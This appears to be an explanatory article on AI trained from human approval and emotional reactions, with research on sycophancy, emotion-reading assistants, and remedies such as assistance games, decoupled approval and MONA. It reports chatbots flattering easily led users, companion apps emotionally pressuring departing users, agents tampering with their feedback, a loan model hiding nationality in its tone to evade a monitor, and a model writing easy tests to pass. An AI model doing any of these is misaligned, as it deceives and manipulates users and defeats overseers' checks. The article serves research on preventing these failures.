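| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

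Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more. When they wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. People thought less of the reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

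The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot was compared with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people enjoy being judged that way, and a tactful chatbot that mentioned the other person's side might have scored as well as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out neutral answers because participants tended to read them as agreement. That is a fair reason, but without that comparison the figures probably overstate how much approval favours sycophancy over ordinary honesty. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the participants who felt vindicated may have been in the right.

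Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked at ratings that people gave in normal use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations without showing them to the researchers. They looked for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with value judgements and actions that were not really their own. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting him, declared somebody's partner a narcissist, or written a user's romantic messages in full. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle.

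The team then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of problem, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the software had flagged as moderate or severe.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter had sent a message that Claude drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". People seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. Part of the difference comes from the method, though, because the software often identified the second group by their expressions of regret.

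These ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Most had also asked for the verdict or script they received. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which would be a different problem from flattery.

However, a company does not have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, trained by the company to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers changed the problem little, so the reward model avoided the bias in users' ratings but did not correct the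 behaviour.

### Is approval really the cause?

Chatbots might have become sycophantic without being rewarded for it, because people often write encouraging things to one another and models learn to imitate what people write. Williams and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much sycophancy came from this text rather than from reinforcement learning. Their own model often agreed with users' politics even before they trained it on approval, and that training increased the habit. But the model had already been through other training, so the earlier agreement can't be attributed to imitation alone.

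Training on paid raters' choices gives a model the same incentive as training on users' approval, because a rater's choice is also an expressed reaction. Explanations that blame raters' tastes therefore overlap with those that blame users' approval. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, for example, reward models favoured giving in to a mistaken user on 30–40% of prompts. Training on users' approval differs in that the person judging the answer is the one with the mistaken belief, and the model knows something about her.

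*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* cites a finding by Ibrahim and others that training models to sound warmer made them more likely to accept users' false statements in emotional conversations. Training a model to follow a friendly style guide may therefore be enough to cause this problem, even if the company never collects ratings from users.

Comparing one model before and after approval training can separate these causes, which comparing different companies' chatbots can't do because each has had all the kinds of training. Williams and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison, as did El and Zou, and both found that the training mostly made the models behave worse. The ChatGPT update also supports this conclusion, but less clearly, because it included several other changes. Imitation and raters' tastes probably explain why nearly every chatbot flatters people a little, but not why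 a chatbot would flatter the people with red armbands and not the people with blue ones.

The causes also reinforce each other, since the flattery that a model picks up from human writing gives approval training something to strengthen.

### Sycophancy in current models

The widest survey of sycophancy, part of the same project as the experiments on quarrels, tested 11 models between March and August 2025 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several small open-weight models. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, they approved of what the user had done or planned about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for human advisers.

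The Reddit figure is hard to interpret because all 2,000 posters had lost the vote. A model could score badly either by being lenient with everybody or by being unable to tell who was at fault. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* treats these as separate problems, and only a test that includes people who were not at fault can distinguish them. The top answers on Reddit also reflect one community's idea of right and wrong, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgements.

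The 51% figure is for the chatbots of 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer generations since, so it may be too high or too low for today's. The only trend comes from Anthropic's rated conversations, where the share that the software flagged rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the share rose because Claude had changed, different people had started rating it, or users had become more comfortable revealing their troubles.

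A better score on the next survey would not rule out the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, because their 2% chatbot passed the standard tests as easily as the model they started with. They exposed the behaviour by giving the chatbot the same problem twice, once from a user whose notes described an independent person and once from a user who seemed easy to lead, and comparing the answers. Anyone with access to a current chatbot could run the same comparison.

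## What changes when an assistant can read faces and voices?

Users decide whether to press a thumbs-up button, but they have much less control over their faces and voices. An *affect-aware assistant* estimates a user's emotion from facial expression, tone of voice, body language or wording, and acts on the estimate. Researchers have built, with modest success, small machines that learn from smiles, much as Hibbard proposed. No large assistant is publicly known to train on its users' facial reactions.

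### Three uses for an emotion detector

An assistant can choose its next reply based on its reading of the user's emotion. Hume AI sells a voice interface that does this. When Tech Brew (2025) tried it, the screen showed emotions it had detected, such as "confusion" and "relief", and the assistant responded accordingly. The reporters found it slightly exhausting, like small talk with an overly emotive stranger. *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes an AI tutor that changes the wording and pace of a lesson according to the pupil's mood.

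Such a tutor may not be rewarded for the pupil's next expression. If its designers wrote a rule to slow down when a pupil sounds confused, it will follow the rule whether or not the pupil cheers up. But an assistant can also use the emotions it detects to learn about the person it is talking to, which matters if it is trained on some other reward. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval had to work out from text which users would reward bad advice. A chatbot that hears its users could also use a hesitant voice as a clue.

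Developers can also use the readings to measure their product. Hume AI offers its customers analytics that include expression measurements and satisfaction metrics. Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant every month and keeps the one that leaves callers sounding happier. After a year, these twelve choices will have changed the assistant much as a very slow training reward would. Unlike in training, people make each choice, so they can ask why a version did better and reject it if the answer is flattery. They may not do so, however. OpenAI released its flattering update to ChatGPT in 2025 although some of its testers felt uneasy about it.

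The machine Hibbard described uses the reading itself as the training reward, so nobody has to approve each change.

### Machines that learned from faces

In July 2015 the advertising agency M&C Saatchi put up a poster with a camera at a bus shelter on Oxford Street in London. A genetic algorithm varied the poster's words, layout, font and pictures, making new designs from the most successful old ones with a few random changes. According to Bauer Media Outdoor (2015), a partner in the project, the camera measured engagement by whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral. Joseph (2015) reported in *Rise of the machines* that a design counted as successful when people looked at it, so a shocking picture might have survived as easily as a funny one. An article in The Conversation pointed out that the advertiser did not understand why people were smiling. Both launch reports appeared during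 the trial and gave no results.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, tested the idea more carefully. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. It makes each sketch from a code of 128 numbers. The training had three steps.

1. Webcams recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches, and software measured how amused, contented, sad or concentrated they looked compared with their own average.
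2. A second network learned to predict these reactions from the codes.
3. A third network learned to change the codes so that the predicted reactions improved.

In a pilot with seven people, sketches they rated highly tended to make them look contented (a correlation of 0.58), while poor ones tended to make them frown in concentration (−0.58). The researchers therefore trained the network to increase expressions of amusement and contentment and to reduce those of concentration and sadness.

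After retraining, the network drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, and its rhinoceroses became recognizable. A new group of 76 people looked more amused and less sad when they saw the retrained network's sketches, though the changes in contentment and concentration were too small to be conclusive. Another 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the retrained network's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. This second result is more important, because the network had been rewarded for pleasant expressions and had not trained on anyone's stated preferences.

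Facial expressions were still a noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing and at their own faces on the webcam, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. They also looked sadder as they saw more sketches. These errors probably did little damage, because most had nothing to do with which sketch was on the screen. Smiles of frustration could be a worse source of error. Jaques and colleagues cite earlier research that found people often smile when they are frustrated, so a machine rewarded for smiles might earn more reward by frustrating them.

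Jaques and colleagues thought learning from faces might make AI safer, because a machine motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Hibbard made nearly the same argument, and both leave a gap between what people express and what is in their interest. Their experiment could not test the argument, because the network could only draw. Jaques and colleagues also imagined a home assistant that treats an angry tone as a penalty. This would work well if the assistant kept playing the wrong song. But if it reminded someone to take their medicine and got an irritated answer, it would learn to stop reminding them.

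In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), a robot told jokes, pulled faces and made silly noises for 24 students, one at a time, and learned from their reactions as it performed. Its reward after each performance was the average of the estimated probabilities that the student was smiling and that they were laughing, measured from the punchline onwards. After trying every kind of performance once, the robot usually chose the kind with the highest expected reward, but one time in ten it picked at random.

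Every student watched two sessions of 25 performances, one by the learning robot and one by a robot that chose at random. Over both sessions, the learning robot amused the students no more than the random one did. Only after finding this did Weber and colleagues look at the first session alone. In that session, the 12 students who watched the learning robot showed more amusement than the 12 who watched the random one, by a large margin of 0.87 standard deviations.

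Each group's level of amusement also stayed the same when the groups swapped robots. Weber and colleagues attribute this to first impressions. But with only 12 students in each group, one group may have had more people who laugh easily, which would explain both the difference between the groups and why it lasted.

The learning robot settled on favourites and repeated them. Students sometimes rated the random robot as funnier, and the researchers suspected the students liked the variety. A reward that scores one joke at a time can miss the boredom that builds up over 25 jokes. It can also credit the wrong joke, because some students understood a punchline late and laughed during the next performance.

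None of these machines learned to manipulate people, but that is weak evidence about what a more capable one would learn. A poster that changes its font or a robot that makes faces can't tell someone that a bad idea is brilliant, while an assistant that talks to people can do so in any conversation.

### What companies say they do now

Hume AI's public statements come close to Hibbard's proposal. *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an undated product page, advertises a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In March 2024, in a statement published by Hume AI, its chief executive, Alan Cowen, complained that current AI relied on "superficial human ratings" and proposed building "AI that learns directly from proxies of human happiness". He hoped such an AI would find new ways to make people happy. A guiding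 principle of the company is that algorithms should follow our emotions to serve our preferences.

These statements don't establish that the company uses people's expressions as a training reward. "Learns from users' reactions" could mean that each conversation adjusts the model, or that engineers study the reactions and then build a better version. Contrary Research listed the voice interface among Hume's three core products in January 2026, so it was still on sale then, but that doesn't show how it learns.

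Hume AI also says it encourages customers to look beyond satisfaction and track how conversations affect users over time. If those effects can be measured, they would be a much better target than a cheerful voice during the call.

The training tools that companies describe in more detail mostly use deliberate judgements. Hume AI runs a service in which people rate recordings and compare versions of a model. Its *Audio Decisions API* predicts how human raters would answer a question, such as how natural a voice sounds, and lets developers rank recordings by the predicted answer. A developer could generate ten spoken replies and play the one with the highest predicted rating. This method selects superb flattery when the number of replies gets large. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a test of voice AI built on 785,000 listener ratings of synthetic speech, and advertises the same rating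 platform as a source of data for reinforcement learning. These tools are closer to ordinary chatbot training than to a happiness detector, because the listeners know they are giving a rating.

Nuance Labs took a different approach with Emma, an assistant with an animated face. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) compares the timing of replies from the company's system with the timing of people's replies to 1,785 questions in recorded conversations. The timings overlapped 89% of the time, compared with 35% for the next closest system. An assistant can't improve this score by influencing its user's mood, because the human replies used for comparison are already recorded.

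Other companies are working on this kind of detector but haven't said that they will use it as a reward. Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI wants to teach AI what humans say without words* (2026) describes a Copenhagen company that is building models to interpret tone of voice and body language. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) reports on a Meta patent for a device that would transcribe what a person says and analyse their tone, pace, pauses and breathing. The patent doesn't show that Meta has built the device or trained anything on the results.

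Emotion detectors have become quite good at matching human judgments of expressions, which is a narrower task than reading feelings. Intel's *Do They See What We See?* presents a model that sorts faces into 40 categories of emotion and outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro and Hume AI's software on its makers' own tests. But those tests measure agreement with human annotators about how a face looks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the person felt. The corresponding test for voices uses synthetic speech, which has no speaker to feel anything. In an exhibition hall, 第一财经 found that noise and people's passing expressions made the readings less reliable.

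### More data, and harder to withhold

The robot's software estimated the probability of a smile two and a half times a second. A ten-minute conversation therefore produces 1,500 readings, compared with a single rating from the user. Most of the readings repeat one another, but together they can show which sentence made somebody wince. An assistant that learns from them could learn much faster how to explain things well, and also which compliments work on which people.

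People who distrust a chatbot can stop rating it. They can also cover a camera, but they can't talk to a voice assistant without letting it hear their voice. Keeping a straight face on purpose is also hard. The audience at the Barcelona comedy club laughed even though they had to pay for every laugh.

For the same reason, faces and voices can show what people feel more accurately than ratings do. Canon's employees managed to smile to get through a door, but few people could fake their reactions convincingly through a long conversation. If somebody says "thanks, that's fine" in a flat voice, the assistant may be able to tell from their tone that it wasn't fine.

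But an accurate reading of how people feel now helps only when the feeling is a good guide to whether the assistant helped them. Here are three invented conversations:

| What the assistant does | Rating | Face and voice | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a polite user a useless answer | Good | Disappointed | No |
| Praises a bad business plan, and the user believes it | Good | Delighted | No |
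| Persuades a user to see a doctor about a lump | Good | Frightened | Yes |

A reward based on face and voice would correct the mistake in the top row. It would not correct the one in the business plan case, because the delight is real. Unlike the rating, it would penalise the assistant for mentioning the doctor. Because reactions arrive within seconds, it also encourages the assistant to focus on the short term unless designers count how people feel later.

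### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps did when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies.

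In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. PolyBuzz and Talkie did this more than half the time, Replika 31% of the time, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, never did. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others pleaded or hinted at a secret. A few role-played grabbing the user by the arm.

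De Freitas and colleagues don't know where the tactics came from. Companies might have written them into the chatbots' instructions, or training might have produced them. Chai's makers had tried rewarding longer conversations by 2023, but two years later their app used the tactics least often of the five apps, so such a reward may not be the cause. Chatbots may also have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction.

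In an experiment to test whether the tactics work, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion app the researchers had built. Each person then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read nearly the same replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using the app |
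|---|---|---|---|
| Says an ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The comparison makes the tactics look somewhat more effective than they are. An ordinary goodbye ends a conversation, while "one more thing" invites a question, and in the group that received that message, everyone whose replies the researchers classified showed curiosity. The participants had also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may not have been in a hurry. Still, in about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to a machine that ignored what they had said, so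 this is the same kind of manipulation as nagging.

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as well as manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the goodbye tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation.

These chatbots worked through text, so a chatbot doesn't need a camera or microphone to apply emotional pressure. An assistant that could read emotions might even have behaved better in some cases, because some of the extra messages came from angry users. One user asked the arm-grabbing chatbot whether it was threatening them. A system that counts messages would record that reply as a success, while a happiness detector would record the user's anger.

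The hint of "one more thing" would be harder to discourage. It kept people longest and didn't make them more likely to say they would give up the app, although they recognised it as manipulative. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, it made them more curious but didn't change how much they expected to enjoy carrying on (57 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat, compared with 58 for an ordinary goodbye). Rewarding the average amount of smiling over a conversation would therefore do little to encourage the hint, but rewarding the total would encourage it, because a longer conversation leaves more time for smiling.

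## Can a system learn from reactions without being rewarded for manipulating them?

Hibbard's machine earns reward whenever its detector registers a smile, so it gains from any method of producing one. Researchers have proposed several ways to use the information in people's reactions without giving a system a motive to manipulate them. Each prevents some ways of getting a reaction without helping anyone, but none prevents them all.

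### Treating a smile as evidence

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot both try to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the best-known version. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her. If she makes coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself.

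A smile earns this robot nothing. It is useful only if it helps the robot work out what the person wants. In the office described earlier, 80% of happy employees and 20% of unhappy ones smiled as they arrived. Suppose a robot thinks an employee is as likely to be happy as unhappy, and then sees her smile. By Bayes' rule,

P(happy, given a smile) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Once the company installs the door that opens only for a smile, everybody smiles, so the two probabilities of a smile, 0.8 and 0.2, both become 1. The robot learns nothing from the coerced smile, and its probability that the person needs help stays at 0.5. The door would increase the reward of a machine rewarded for smiles, but a robot in an assistance game would do better without it, because it destroys a clue about who needs help. For the same reason, the robot gets no reward for tampering, as long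 as it knows that a fixed face or a doctored recording carries no information.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the general rule that what the robot should conclude from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The robot therefore can't learn what she wants from a smile if she would have smiled regardless.

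People may also change their behaviour to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04, the most she can make herself, but the robot will infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by hiding her slight preference for paperclips. A robot that learned from smiles would have to allow for this too, since people might smile differently once they knew how it used their smiles.

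These games are hard to solve, and early experiments allowed for at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that learns over many rounds. The assistant never sees the person's preference, but it sees how much reward each round produced. That is a reasonable assumption for studying learning, but no instrument could measure happiness this way. If engineers used a happiness detector instead, the assistant would again earn reward for smiles.

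### If the robot misunderstands people

The calculation goes wrong if the robot doesn't know about the door. It will take a forced smile for a free one and become 80% sure that an unhappy employee is happy. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this kind of error, in which the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. In the most extreme case, the robot becomes confident that the person wants the opposite of what she really wants.

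The robot also needs to know how people make mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. A robot that thinks she is roughly rational will infer that the small reward is nearly as good. In the paper's tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A robot that assumes people are roughly rational would also conclude that the player who means to stop at ten and is still playing at one wanted to stay up.

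No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can make the robot's estimate of what people want arbitrarily wrong. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in that estimate grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. This is encouraging for ordinary use, because improving the model would then help the robot learn what people want. It is less encouraging for a strong optimiser, which will select whichever plans its model of people overrates.

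A deeper objection is that people may not have fixed preferences to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other methods, but points out that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also keeps the person's preferences fixed throughout the game, so it doesn't cover Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist.

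### A utility function that looks past the sensor

Hibbard arrived at a related idea while working on a different problem, the *delusion box*, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The box is an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.8 by doing its job, but could observe a reward of 1 at every step by using the box. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, its expected average reward is at least P if it tries the box and at most 0.8P + (1 − P) if it ignores it. Trying the box is the better choice once P exceeds five sixths, and exploring can raise P above that level. The agent will then use the box to observe a perfect reward and neglect its job.

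Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He gave the example of his dogs, who were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cared about the dogs in that mental picture. A film could show him other dogs without changing what he believed about his own.

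In one of his two worked examples, an agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next position of a switch, which is reset at random every four steps. An agent that watches the switch gets three of every four predictions right and has to guess the other, so it averages 0.875 points per prediction. It could also overwrite what it sees, but it would then have to guess every time and would average only 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

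Both of Hibbard's examples reward correct guesses, so the agent needs accurate observations. A machine designed to make people happy would also have reason to keep its observations of them accurate, but it could still drug them if its definition of happiness counted drugged people as happy. His method stops the agent from exploiting its reward by manipulating the sensor, but not by manipulating the person's body. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise treats tampering with the inputs to a reward as only one way an agent can exploit it.

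Hibbard also acknowledged that he had offered examples rather than a general proof, and that designers must describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" may not match anything in that model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds an example of a utility function that depends on the state of the world but still favours self-delusion. Hibbard replied privately that his own functions were different in spirit.

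### Taking credit away from manipulation

Another approach keeps the reaction in the reward but gives the system no credit for influencing certain parts of the world. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and we find it hard to say what we want for it, as with political beliefs. They score each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed without the system's influence. In a causal influence diagram, this cuts the path from the action through the delicate part to the reward.

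In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, it will use the short way. (It has no incentive to pull them out.)

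The same change would stop the simulated recommender from showing left-wing users right-wing posts to harden their views. In the earlier arithmetic, eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones brought 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing posts alone. If the score holds the user's views fixed, the plan earns only 0.8 + 22 × 0.4 = 9.6 clicks, so the recommender would score higher by showing only left-wing posts.

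Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a different simulated recommender, whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in their tastes, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the incentive to influence people, so it is safe only where any influence that occurs without that incentive is mostly harmless.

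Engineers also have to estimate how people would have developed without the system. Experiments generally can't show this beyond a single step, so engineers need a good simulation or a simple assumption, such as that tastes would have stayed the same. They must also choose what to treat as delicate. If they choose a user's beliefs, an assistant is no longer rewarded for flattery, which works through a false belief, but it isn't rewarded for a clear explanation either, because that works through a true belief.

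### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is about agents that can interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score comes back, which the supervisor scores 0. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press the button. With *decoupled approval*, the agent asks for a score on an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so the extra 10 points go to whichever action it asked about. Over many rounds, both actions receive the bonus equally often, so working still scores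 one point more on average.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The room stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The table shows one version of their method and three comparisons.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
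| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with a secure reward, but lowered the score by about 7%. Approval without decoupling had already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary reward, though. Both approval agents considered only the current step and left the long-term consequences to the supervisor, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks. A second version with a different learning algorithm tampered more often, in 12% of episodes.

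The supervisor in these tests was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and a person would make more mistakes. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, and it seems particularly unlikely when the system tampers with a person. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist raises his approval of conspiracy theories but not of everything else. Asking him about a different video doesn't help if he answers after he has changed.

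### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the one-step idea to language models. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

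In the earlier two-day example, an assistant that counted only today's smile preferred flattery, by 0.8 to 0.6. With MONA, the overseer adds a forecast for tomorrow to today's score. If the forecast is 0.3 after flattery and 0.6 after honest help, honest help scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. The assistant can't gain today by planning to conceal the flattery tomorrow, because tomorrow's actual smiles don't count towards today's choice. Tomorrow, however, concealment will still earn a smile unless the overseer objects. MONA stops the assistant from setting up a trick over several steps, but it doesn't prevent one-step tricks.

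In the clearest experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality always indicated it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities than for others, and then to decide based on the tone. It scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and the second model detected almost none of this.

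MONA did not reward the rewriting step for improving the later decision, and changing the nationality no longer affected the result. The model scored about as well as it could without that information. This score was lower, but the extra points had come from using nationality, which nobody wanted the model to do.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were very easy to pass, so it got high marks for bad programs. The MONA model got lower marks, but its programs did better on independent tests.

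MONA would hurt performance in a task where the best strategy looks wrong to everybody. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems, because they think developers can still catch and correct those systems' mistakes. They also say it can't cure sycophancy, since a flattering answer takes only one step.

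The overseer must judge without seeing what happened next. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions a frozen model made after reading each rewritten application, the trained model went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in its tone.

### Waiting until people know

This warning conflicts with another remedy, asking people for their judgement after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a chatbot that advised shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened following the purchase. Language models supplied all the training ratings, but 200 people tested the trained chatbots.

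| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The first had learned to claim that products met shoppers' needs when they didn't, and on average its customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. The second chatbot's honesty barely lowered its immediate ratings in this case.

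Shopping suits the method unusually well because a single fact determines whether the advice was good, and the shopper soon learns it. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Flattery that nobody ever discovers would still earn high ratings after the delay. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the new training reduced the model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

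The two teams' results are compatible. In the loan experiment, the frozen model read the trained model's text, which could therefore influence the outcome that produced the approval. The simulator in the shopping experiment can run without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome. Delayed judgement is therefore safest when the outcome doesn't depend on what the system says about it. That is harder to arrange outside a simulation, where an assistant may still be talking to the customer when the television arrives.

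### Asking a different question

Social media companies have more experience with alternative signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what people from seven platforms and several universities knew about them. Five of the seven platforms already asked users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. The answers let a platform avoid rewarding a post for clicks from people who would rather not have seen it.

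In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to that question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Scores for post quality can also help. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality scores from a group of users' feeds, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment, so they may reject changes whose benefits would appear only later.

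In the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, ranking tweets by readers' stated wishes barely reduced hostility to the other side, but promoting constructive posts reduced polarisation slightly.

A survey answer is still an expressed reaction, and it has its own weaknesses. Few people answer, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between the predictions and real answers, which leaves plenty of error for a ranking algorithm to exploit. Wording also matters, because people often answer differently when asked about their own anger at a post than when asked about the anger they expect in others.

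People also learn to game the new signals. Twitter users have reported posts to help themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much one person's reports count. Random surveys are harder to exploit because users can't choose when to receive one. But a company can keep changing the question until the answers support what it already wanted to do. According to former employees, Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

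Designers can also penalise a system for changing what people want. This worked fairly well for the simulated recommender rewarded on three versions of its users' tastes. But a penalty on every change from the starting point would give the system a reason to prevent changes that people would have welcomed, such as Bob learning to enjoy exercise.

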